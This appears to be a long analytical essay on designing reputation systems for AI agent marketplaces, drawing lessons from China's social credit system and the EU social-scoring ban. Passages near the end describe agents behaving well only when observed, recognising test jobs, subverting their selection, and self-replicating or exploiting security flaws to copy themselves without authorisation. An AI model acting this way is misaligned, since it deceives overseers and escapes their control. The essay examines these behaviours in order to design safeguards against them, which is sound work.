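Even a correct ANS record doesn't prove how the agent has behaved in the past. It also doesn't prevent whitewashing, because a dishonest operator can register another domain. According to the project's site, ANS establishes identity, and applications determine what an agent may do.

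A reputation system could still attach its records to ANS names. Because each name includes a version number, the system would have to decide whether an update starts a new record or continues the old one. It could log signed receipts and complaints under each name, so that operators couldn't delete the complaints. False complaints would also be permanent, so the log would need a way to add corrections that readers couldn't overlook.

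## China's social credit system as a warning

Browser makers exclude only companies that sell certificates, but China's courts and government agencies use similar methods, mainly public records, ratings and blacklists, on ordinary businesses and people. This effort, known as social credit, began as a response to dishonesty. The *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, complained of commercial fraud, fake goods and tax evasion. It also said that people faced too few consequences for breaking trust, a problem that designers of reputation systems for AI agents would recognise. The government wanted credit records to cover the whole of society by 2020, with rewards for those who kept their word and penalties for those who didn't.

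### Many systems and no national score

China does not give each citizen a single score that rises and falls with their behaviour, though many people outside the country believe it does. Pekingnology's *Beijing reins in the social credit system to prevent official abuse* compares the blacklists to Britain's public register of insolvent people. Its writer works for the state news agency Xinhua, but outside specialists also describe a patchwork. Backer (2025), commenting on that year's central guidance in *中共中央办公厅国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见*, thinks the early ambitions did point towards one grand system, but that officials competing for control of data and penalties defeated them. Szwajnoch (2025), in *Beyond Trust and Authoritarian Surveillance*, likewise treats the system as the work of a fragmented bureaucracy.

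The court blacklist is the best-known part of the social credit system. Many people who lost civil cases didn't pay, so in 2013 the Supreme People's Court began publishing their names online. The list also gives partly obscured identity card numbers, according to Cao's *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (2026). Courts can separately bar debtors from buying things like flights and stays in luxury hotels. Courts in Fujian province made about 94,000 blacklist entries and restricted spending about 425,000 times between the start of 2025 and August 2026, according to Xinhua's *《福建省社会信用条例》将于9月16日起施行* (2026).

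The State Council's *Guiding Opinions Concerning Establishing and Perfecting Incentives for Promise-Keeping* (2016) called for joint punishment, in which many agencies penalise someone whom one of them has blacklisted.

Companies do get ratings. Fujian's market regulator sorts 2.28 million firms into four classes by risk. It normally leaves alone the 598,000 firms in class A, inspects those in class B at most once a year, and watches classes C and D closely. Tax offices issue their own ratings.

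Some cities have also given residents points. The most famous scheme is in Rongcheng, in Shandong province. Mistreanu (2018) reported in *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory* that each adult there started with 1,000 points, lost five for a traffic ticket and could gain 30 for an award from the city. In Xiamen, in Fujian province, residents with a good score can see a doctor before paying. Xinhua reports that about a million people have signed up and that 67 public hospitals take part. This works more like a small credit card than a judgment of someone's character, since the credit available averages roughly 1,080 yuan per person.

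### What the central government has changed

By 2019, local governments had built their own systems with little oversight, and penalties kept growing in scope, a problem criticized in Caixin Global's *China urgently needs standardized punishments for credit violations* (2019). A year later, the State Council tried to limit these systems with instructions translated in DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions Concerning Further Perfecting Structures to Restrain Trust-Breaking* (2020). Agencies could record misconduct only on the basis of a legally valid document, such as a court judgment, and had to match the penalty to the offence. They also had to review their existing measures and, by the end of 2021, make their blacklists comply or abolish them.

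The 2025 guidance that Backer comments on limits personal ratings further. Local governments that rate individuals may use the results only as a reference when giving rewards, and the ratings may not include private information or anything unrelated to credit. But the guidance expands the system elsewhere by adding serious-offender lists for the property market, the internet, the job market and long-term energy contracts.

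China developed several more social credit rules in 2026. According to gmt8press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026), a national catalogue now lists 13 kinds of information that agencies may record, and a companion list contains 14 penalties. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) describes a plan for unified rules on rating companies.

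China still has no national social credit law, although the government published a draft in 2022 and the 2025 guidance called for one. NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* listed it as not yet enacted in January 2026. NPCSC's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), the legislature's agenda for the year, lists 34 bills for review and others in preparation, but not the social credit law. Provinces have meanwhile passed their own rules, and Fujian's took effect on September 16.

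### Public approval and evidence of effects

Kostka (2019), in *China's social credit systems and public opinion*, surveyed 2,209 internet users across China in 2018 and found that 80 percent approved of social credit systems and only 1 percent disapproved. Approval was higher among older, richer and better-educated respondents.

It isn't clear what the respondents were approving of. Only 7 percent knew that they were part of a government scheme, whereas most had used commercial ones, which offer things like rentals without a deposit. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) surveyed 750 students in three regions and told some of them how the government could use the system for repression. These students supported it significantly less. Telling others that it helped maintain social order didn't raise support.

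Respondents may also be afraid to criticise the government. A list experiment can get around this by asking people how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half of them get a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with it. *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2019) used this method in China and found support for the regime about 25 percentage points lower than in direct questions. The 80 percent approval reported for social credit may therefore be too high, though a gap of the same size would still leave a majority in favour.

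Evidence that the system makes people more honest is weaker still. Cao reports that the number of people added to the court blacklist keeps falling. China Daily's *Market entities' credit performance up* (2026) reports more businesses with good tax records and more that have repaired bad ones. Both trends would be expected if the penalties worked, but they could also reflect courts listing fewer debtors or agencies making repair easier. Neither report compares similar people or firms with and without the system. The clearest practical benefit is in Fujian, where on-site inspections have fallen by more than half since 2025, according to Xinhua.

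### Penalties that spill over

Under the 2025 guidance, a person or company on a serious-offender list can lose access to government funds, tax breaks, public contracts, stock issues and civil service jobs. A company can't always opt out of the system. The lawyers Ning and Wu note that some records cover every business, and that their effects cross regions, industries and sectors.

Some spillover is necessary, because indirect reciprocity depends on third parties refusing to cooperate with offenders. Spillover is harder to justify when the offence is a poor predictor of the offender's behaviour in the new setting. A property developer that cheated home buyers may well cheat bondholders too, but an agent's record of late translations is no reason to refuse to let it book freight.

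Spillover also multiplies the harm done by mistakes. Suppose an operator earns equal amounts in five marketplaces, and each marketplace wrongly bars 2 percent of honest operators every year. If each ban applies only in the marketplace that imposed it, an honest operator can expect to lose 2 percent of its business a year. If every marketplace honours every ban and the mistakes are independent, the operator has a 9.6 percent chance each year of losing all of it. Joint bans will still tempt marketplaces, because a real cheat would lose five times as much business as under a single ban. The 2025 guidance already encourages China's online platforms to restrict dishonest merchants jointly.

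The best safeguard is to limit each record to a stated purpose. Marketplaces could share records of proven theft or fraud, which are relevant almost anywhere, and keep separate scores for speed and quality to themselves. Changhao's *2025 Recording & Review Report* describes how the Chinese legislature's reviewers rejected a Shanghai rule that barred anyone with a criminal record from applying for permanent local registration. Their conclusion that such restrictions must be genuinely necessary and confined to a specific scope suggests a suitable test for marketplace records.

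### Wrong and outdated entries

A correct entry can become misleading as it ages. China's central bank runs a separate system of loan records, in which a late payment stays visible for five years after the borrower has repaid. After the pandemic, these records hurt people who had fallen behind but later repaid in full. In December 2025, the bank therefore announced that it would stop showing late payments of up to 10,000 yuan from 2020 to 2025 if the borrower repaid by the end of March 2026, People's Daily reports.

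Other records now fall under a general procedure called credit repair. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* (2025) reports that national rules for credit repair came into force on April 1, 2026. The rules, reprinted in Yuzhong District Development and Reform Commission's *关于转发《信用修复管理办法》的通知* (2026), give people and companies a right to apply once they have corrected the misconduct and met their obligations, with some exceptions. If the application succeeds, the authorities must lift the penalties and stop publishing and sharing the entry. In Fujian, about 71,000 people and 9,500 companies have completed repairs since the start of 2025.

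AI agents' records would go out of date much faster. Five years is far too long to keep a record of a fault in software that changes every month, but Cairn's ratings lose half their weight in three days, which is far too soon for theft. The expiry date should therefore depend on the cause. The record of a technical fault could expire once the new version had passed enough tests, and deliberate fraud by an operator could stay on record for years.

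It is hard to make entries expire in a public log that nobody can erase. The log could mark an entry as expired, but a stranger could still read it and a marketplace could still use an old copy. It would be safer to log only a hash of each complaint and keep the text somewhere that allows deletion.

### Weak appeal

When the State Council announced its 2020 reforms, Xinhua quoted analysts who said that credit records were difficult to repair and people's rights were inadequately protected. The new instructions required agencies to give a person the reasons before putting them on a serious-offender list, and to check any objection within a time limit. They also banned fees for repairing a record. But the agency that wants to list someone can check the objection itself, and it may be reluctant to find that it was wrong.

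An agent's operator could face a worse version of this. A program might lower the agent's score overnight because of a pattern in the ratings, without telling anyone why. On an open blockchain register, nobody may have the authority to correct a mistake. A marketplace should give the operator the evidence, allow time to respond before a ban begins, and send disputes to someone who didn't make the original decision. Emergencies such as ongoing theft would justify an immediate ban, provided the review followed quickly.

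Appeals cost money, and a cheat can use them to delay a penalty. A deposit, returned if the appeal succeeds, would discourage this, but it would have to be low enough for an honest operator that had just lost its income to afford.

### Officials who add offences

A system for punishing cheating can also be used to punish people who inconvenience those in power. Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, started an early points scheme in 2010. According to *China invents the digital totalitarian state*, published by The Economist in 2016, residents could lose points for petitioning higher authorities for help, which is one of the few ways to complain about local officials. Even state-controlled newspapers criticised the scheme.

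The pressure comes from ordinary agencies as well as from officials who want to silence critics. Once a blacklist exists, every agency with a rule that people ignore has a reason to use it, because adding an offence to the list is easier than enforcing the rule some other way. The 2014 plan already covered areas as different as mine safety and price tags.

The owner of an agent marketplace would have similar temptations. It might mark agents down for sending customers to a competitor, or for helping them compare fees, and call this a lack of cooperation. Agents would then learn to serve the marketplace. (Whether the norm itself rewards good conduct is a separate question.)

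Since 2020, China has tried to limit the system's expansion with closed lists. Agencies may record and punish only what the national catalogue or a legally valid local supplement includes, and officials who go further can be held liable. A marketplace could likewise publish a complete list of what affects a score and give notice before adding to it. Closed lists slow expansion but can't prevent it, because whoever controls the list can lengthen it, as the central government did in 2025. Marketplaces would face more pressure to restrain themselves if operators could take their records to other marketplaces.

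### Penalties for association

The court blacklist includes individual debtors and the representatives of companies that don't pay. Listing representatives has a practical purpose, since they could otherwise leave the debt behind in one company and start another. But the spending restrictions also stop debtors from sending their children to expensive private schools, so a child can lose a school place because of a parent's debt, even though the child had no part in the decision and can't pay.

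Reputation systems for AI agents would often have to judge by association too. Grouping wallets by their source of money, for example, can put an honest customer in the same group as a cheat. A marketplace might also penalise every agent that runs on the same model as one that stole, or every agent that had traded with the thief.

The safeguard is to require evidence that the penalised party controlled the misconduct or could have prevented it. A shared funding source would be a good reason to investigate a group of wallets or temporarily give their ratings less weight, but not enough to ban their owners. If a model had a dangerous fault, a marketplace could suspend every agent that used it without marking any operator's own record.

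### The European ban on social scoring

Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned certain kinds of social scoring by companies as well as governments. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over time according to their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies only if the resulting score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

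If a freelance translator runs one agent and it has a record of late deliveries, a marketplace could probably use that record lawfully to decide which translation jobs to offer the agent, because the setting is the same and the response is moderate. It could well be illegal for a landlord's AI system to reject the translator as a tenant because of that record.

The ban protects only natural persons, so it normally doesn't cover a company's rating. According to the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban may still apply if a company's score combines evaluations of individual people and directly affects them. The ban also covers only AI systems, and a simple average of customers' ratings might not count as one. A marketplace's own rules would therefore need to protect agents' operators as well.

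### Records of software and records of people

One reply is that keeping records about software need not do the same moral harm. If AI agents have no interests of their own, an agent barred from a marketplace loses nothing that matters to it, unlike a person barred from flying, who may miss a funeral. Its operator can repair or replace it. A marketplace could then act on weaker evidence than would be fair against a person, and keep more detailed records of an agent's work than anyone should keep of a human worker's.

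This is convincing for a large company with hundreds of agents, but much less so for the translator, who would lose their living if the marketplace barred the agent. An agent's history can also reveal a lot about its owner. *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (IANS, November 2026) reported a Chinese legal scholar's warning that adding AI to social credit could create a large-scale surveillance system. Detailed records from personal agents would be useful to such a system.

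The reply also conflicts with how reputation works. A record can deter a dishonest operator only if it follows the operator, and when the operator is one person, the record becomes a record of that person.

Marketplaces could reduce the conflict by keeping one record for the software version and another for its operator. Ordinary faults, such as slow or careless work, would go on the version's record and disappear when the operator replaced that version. Only proven fraud and unpaid debts would go on the operator's record, with notice, appeal and an expiry date. If each operator had one certified pseudonym per marketplace, as Friedman and Resnick proposed, the marketplace could keep a cheat from returning, and the translator's landlord would still have no name to look up. Warning other marketplaces would mean linking the cheat's pseudonyms, so it should require the strongest evidence.

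## Which agents a reputation system would select for

For reputation to make cooperative agents spread, four things have to happen. Good conduct has to raise an agent's reputation, and a better reputation has to bring it more business. More business has to lead to more copies of the agent or influence how developers train its successors. Finally, the copies have to inherit the disposition that caused the good conduct. Fair rules for keeping records therefore don't guarantee that agents will behave better.

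If the whole chain holds, a modest advantage is enough for cooperative agents to become the large majority. Suppose they start at 1 percent of a population and multiply 20 percent faster per cycle than the others. A cycle is one round in which operators compare results and switch to what works. The ratio of cooperative agents to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each cycle. Since 1.2²⁵ is about 95, cooperative agents make up roughly half of the population after 25 cycles and about 99 percent after 50.

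| Growth advantage per cycle | Cycles needed to go from 1 percent to half |
|---|---|
| **20%** | 25 |
| **10%** | 48 |
| **5%** | 94 |
| **1%** | 462 |

This calculation treats the advantage as fixed. In the image-scoring model, discriminators this rare would earn less than defectors, so the example fits a marketplace that already makes everyone check scores.

The speed of selection also depends on the length of a cycle. An operator can rewrite an agent's instructions every week and complete 25 cycles in about half a year. If developers released a new model every three months, 25 cycles would take more than six years. Reputation would therefore probably shape instructions and tools long before it shaped the models themselves.

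### Where the advantage can leak away

Suppose the 20 percent is what cooperative agents would gain if customers saw all their conduct and cared about nothing else. If ratings capture only half the difference in conduct, and half the customers choose by price alone, the advantage shrinks to about 5 percent. Now suppose that uncooperative agents save money by cutting corners and that this lets them grow 6 percent faster. The ratio of cooperative agents to the others then falls by about 1 percent each cycle.

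There is good evidence that reputation brings business, although the premium for an established eBay seller was only about 8 percent. We know much less about whether agents that win more business get copied more. The extra income goes to the operator, who may not spend it on running more copies, and a rival may copy a successful agent's prices instead of its honesty. If success doesn't lead to copying, good records reward some operators without changing the mix of agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a reproducible way to tell when an AI deployment has become capable of evolving. The designer of a reputation system would need a similar way to measure whether success leads to copying.

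Even faithful copying can miss what made an agent good. A purchasing agent's clean record might come from its model, its instructions, a spending limit, or an employee who checks every order. A rival company that adopts the same model without the employee may get a much worse agent. *The Selfish Machine* adds that developers borrow features from each other and sometimes replace whole designs, which makes the lines of descent that selection acts on less distinct. Hendrycks thinks new models still inherit traits from earlier ones, because developers who train a model from scratch reuse the data, designs and training environments that worked before.

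### Agents that learn to cooperate

An agent can also change through its own experience. In reinforcement learning, actions that bring more reward become more likely, much as strategies that earn more become more common in a population. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* shows that similar equations can describe both processes, and tests whether self-interested agents learn to cooperate when they have reputations.

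Each agent kept a table of estimates of how much it would earn in the long run by helping or refusing, given its own reputation and what it knew of its partner's. It usually chose the action with the higher estimate, sometimes acted at random, and updated the table after each batch of encounters. At the start, the tables favoured refusal in every situation.

The test of image scoring used 100 agents with b = 5 and c = 1, each with a 90 percent chance of knowing its partner's reputation. They went from refusing everyone to helping partners with good reputations. In further simulations, agents that started as defectors reached each of the leading-eight strategies.

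The conditions were quite favourable. Reputations were public, and the researchers imposed the norm, so the agents learned only how to act under it. For the leading eight, the analysis assumes nearly perfect knowledge of reputations. Cooperation is then stable if γ, the weight on the next round's payoff, exceeds c/b, as with public gossip. For image scoring, γq must exceed c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent that knows half of its partners' reputations (q = 1/2) would need a γ above two thirds. The image-scoring agents also could not help partners with bad reputations, which kept out the unconditional helpers that undermine this norm in other models.

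Learners surrounded by defectors have little reason to help, so they need some luck to start cooperating. In the image-scoring test, the agents at first chose entirely at random whether to help good partners, and the random share then fell to 1 percent. The early randomness gave cooperation a head start that it wouldn't have in a market of settled defectors. Small batches also helped, because they made the estimates noisier. In a separate game where both mutual cooperation and mutual defection were stable, agents with small batches moved to cooperation faster.

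The condition on γ could be hard to meet in practice. If a developer scores an agent on each task as soon as the task ends, later gains and losses from reputation don't affect training, and γ is effectively zero. The developer would have to include those gains and losses in the reward.

The agents also learn an action for each situation, not a general concern for others. If they could tell whether anyone would record an encounter, the same calculation would favour refusing to help in unrecorded ones, because refusing would save c and have no later effect. The reasoning models that stopped helping when nobody would report on them behaved this way.

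### Natural selection or breeding

Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AI systems, meaning systems that spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. On his account, companies that hand more decisions to AI will outcompete those that hold back, and the agents they use will tend to do better with looser constraints. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and it gains whenever it can break the law unnoticed. Rivals copy it, and because AI generations are short, the trait can spread before anyone responds. On this view, a reputation system makes some misconduct unprofitable but also rewards agents that are good at not getting caught.

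The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that selection doesn't have to favour selfishness. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's three conditions, yet breeders have produced many gentle and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. They have also produced fighting dogs, so the result depends on what the breeders want. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks draws his conclusion from blind selection, whereas developers, regulators and customers choose AI systems with some foresight.

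They also point out that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Regulation and better engineering also helped make flying safer.

If AI development is a kind of breeding, developers can use reputation records to select agents. The airline example is encouraging, but plane crashes are widely reported, while an agent that quietly steers its customers towards a favoured supplier may never be noticed. Developers' choices can outweigh selection for selfishness only if developers can see the trait they want to remove and are willing to lose some income to remove it.

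### Good conduct and the appearance of it

Suppose 80 percent of encounters go on record, and agents can tell in advance which ones will. An agent that always helps and one that helps only on the record will both have perfect reputations. With b = 3 and c = 1, the first gains 3 − 1 = 2, as before, while the second gains 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 on average.

If agents multiply in proportion to their gains, the second kind initially grows 10 percent faster and goes from 1 percent to half of the population in fewer than 50 cycles. Once everyone behaves this way, each agent gains only 1.6. The reputation system has still done a lot of good, since defectors earn 0 among themselves, but it has selected for agents that cooperate 80 percent of the time and appear to always cooperate.

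The same problem arises if an agent behaves well only while the stakes are small. A thousand honest ten-dollar jobs are weak evidence of what it would do with $50,000, and stealing that sum could be worth more to it than the reputation it had built.

*The Selfish Machine* considers whether an agent might hide selfish motives from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich object that such an agent must already be selfish, so the argument assumes what it sets out to explain. But an agent that helps only when its actions are recorded needs no hidden motive, since selection could favour this habit simply because it saves money.

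Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* gives the example of a moth with a deceptive pattern on its wings. The moth has no idea that it is deceiving anyone, but the pattern spread because it helped moths survive. Boudry argues that language models are different because, once they are deployed, their spread doesn't depend on whether they deceive anyone. A reputation system could create that dependence, because if agents with good records are copied more, so are agents that got their good records by deception.

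Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people will increasingly have to judge AI systems by outward behaviour, which limits their ability to test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts that this carries some risk but notes that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. The comparison is less reassuring for an agent that can work out what its breeders are looking for. *The Selfish Machine* concedes that a selfish agent with this ability could be expected to subvert its own domestication.

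The best practical answer is to make checks unpredictable. If agents can't tell which encounters will go on record, they can't save their good behaviour for those. In the example, an agent saves 1 by refusing off the record and loses 3 if it loses its good reputation, so a marketplace would need to secretly check just over a third of the encounters that agents thought were off the record. If losing a good reputation did ten times as much harm, checking just over one in 30 would be enough, but an honest agent that failed by accident would also suffer more.

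A marketplace could do this with test jobs that look like real ones, including some with high stakes. But the tests would also select for agents that recognised them. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes the same effect in pests and bacteria, as the ones best at evading destruction go on to reproduce. So the tests would have to keep changing, and developers would still need to work on agents' motives directly, as Hendrycks recommends.

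### Norms that reward the wrong conduct

An agent whose conduct matches its record may still be following a bad rule. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) showed that punishment can make almost any behaviour stable, even one that is costly and benefits nobody, if the group also punishes members who fail to punish.

Punishing someone usually leaves the punisher worse off, so people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others can exploit those who do it (Henrich and Boyd, 2001). This is less of an obstacle with reputation, because a donor who refuses to help someone keeps what they would have given. When punishing is less of a burden, both good and bad norms are easier to maintain.

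Suppose a marketplace counts an agent as good only if it helps good recipients, which lowers its payoff by 1, and follows a pointless rule, which lowers its payoff by x. An agent that does neither saves 1 + x but loses a reputation worth 3, so it does better to comply as long as x is below 2. Without the rule, each agent would gain 2 from cooperation, so the rule could use up nearly all of that gain.

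A cartel would be easier still, because its members benefit from the rule. Sellers' agents could treat any agent that undercut an agreed price as bad and refuse to deal with it. Under stern judging, an agent that kept dealing with the discounter would lose its own good reputation, so the discounter would struggle to find partners. Reputation could enforce obedience in the same way. If a marketplace marked agents down for disobeying its owner, an agent that refused to help with fraud would get the same bad mark as one that refused to do its job.

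One reply is that a rule that could last may never arise, because people choose a marketplace's norms and customers can leave for a competitor with better ones. That protection is weak if one marketplace dominates or if the sellers' agents set up the arrangement among themselves. Giving those harmed by the agents' conduct a say in the scores would help. In the cartel example, buyers would rate the sellers' agents, and the discounter would score well.

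### People with little to offer

A reputation system can also leave some people out. Hendrycks fears that humans will one day have little to offer AI systems, and compares this to how people rarely cooperate with ravens. If no agent in a group thinks less of a member for refusing to help an outsider, helping does nothing for the member's reputation, so refusing is the best reply however well the outsider has behaved.

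Some psychologists think people assume by default that indirect reciprocity applies mainly within their own group. Tateishi and Imada tested part of this idea in their experiment with 604 people. They told participants that they belonged to a Klee or Kandinsky group, based on which artist's paintings they preferred, and asked them to rate donors from both groups. When a donor had helped, the recipient's reputation affected the rating more if donor and recipient both belonged to the participant's own group, but participants also took it into account for outsiders. AI agents might make similar distinctions between agents from different developers, or between agents and people.

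Hendrycks's argument understates an advantage of indirect reciprocity: the recipient doesn't have to be able to repay the help. If a register treated refusing to help a person with nothing to offer like any other unjustified refusal, agents that needed a good reputation would do better to help. Boyd and Richerson's result shows that a group can keep a rule stable whether it is harmful or, like this one, good for people.

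Competition between groups could undermine the rule, because a group of agents that dropped it would save the resources spent on helping outsiders and might grow faster than a group that kept it. To prevent this, people would need to retain enough control over computing power, money or the law to put groups that dropped the rule at a disadvantage. Reputation can extend that influence to people who have none of their own, but it can't replace people's control over these resources and laws.

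### When copies fail together

Successful selection also has the drawback of reducing variety. In the opening example, one type makes up about 99 percent of the population after 50 cycles. If these agents all run on the same model, they may all fail in the same situation.

Suppose each agent has a 1 percent chance of failing at a job, and a customer hires a second agent to check the first. If their failures are independent, both fail on one job in 10,000. If they are copies that fail on the same jobs, both fail on one job in 100. Their scores are the same in either case, because a score measures how often an agent fails, not whether others fail with it.

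Hendrycks points out that farmers plant different varieties so that a single disease can't destroy a whole field, and he expects varied populations of AI systems to be more resilient and therefore to spread more. Selection might then preserve some variety by itself, but only if shared failures happen often enough to influence customers' choices. For example, a fault that appears once in ten years would not slow the spread of a type of agent that took over within a year.

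A marketplace could instead limit the share of jobs that go to any one model. If the best model fails in 1 percent of jobs and the second best in 2 percent, splitting the work equally raises the average failure rate to 1.5 percent, but a fault in one model can then stop at most half of the work. Customers would see the extra failures every day and might never see the benefit, so the marketplace would probably have to impose the limit.

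### Agents that need nobody

Reputation influences an agent only while the agent needs something from others. Suppose it can produce for itself what others would otherwise give it, and doing so lowers its payoff by 0.8. A bad reputation then lowers its payoff by 0.8 instead of 3. Helping lowers its payoff by 1, so it does better to refuse to help, even if everyone sees the refusal.

Greater capability doesn't always have this effect, because it may also reduce what the agent gives up by helping. If that fell to 0.2, the same agent would do better to keep its good reputation. The effect depends on whether the agent gives up less to serve itself than to serve others.

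For now, most agents depend on operators who pay for their computing and who themselves depend on customers, banks and courts. A bad reputation can therefore hurt the operator even if the agent needs nothing. This protection disappears if an agent can obtain computing power and copy itself without an operator. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly prompted to, and others in which they exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorisation.

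In *Evolvable AI*, Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. In an ecosystem scenario, agents that stole computing power could multiply without customers, so a bad record with customers wouldn't slow them down. The three researchers therefore want humans to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

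Boudry thinks they exaggerate how close this danger is, but he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He also expects people would need domesticated AI systems to hunt down any that escaped. Hendrycks sees promise in a similar mechanism, in which cooperators band together against a member that tries to exploit them. Shared records could help the coalition identify the agent and warn others about it. But refusing to deal with the agent would stop it only if the coalition controlled something the agent couldn't steal or make for itself.
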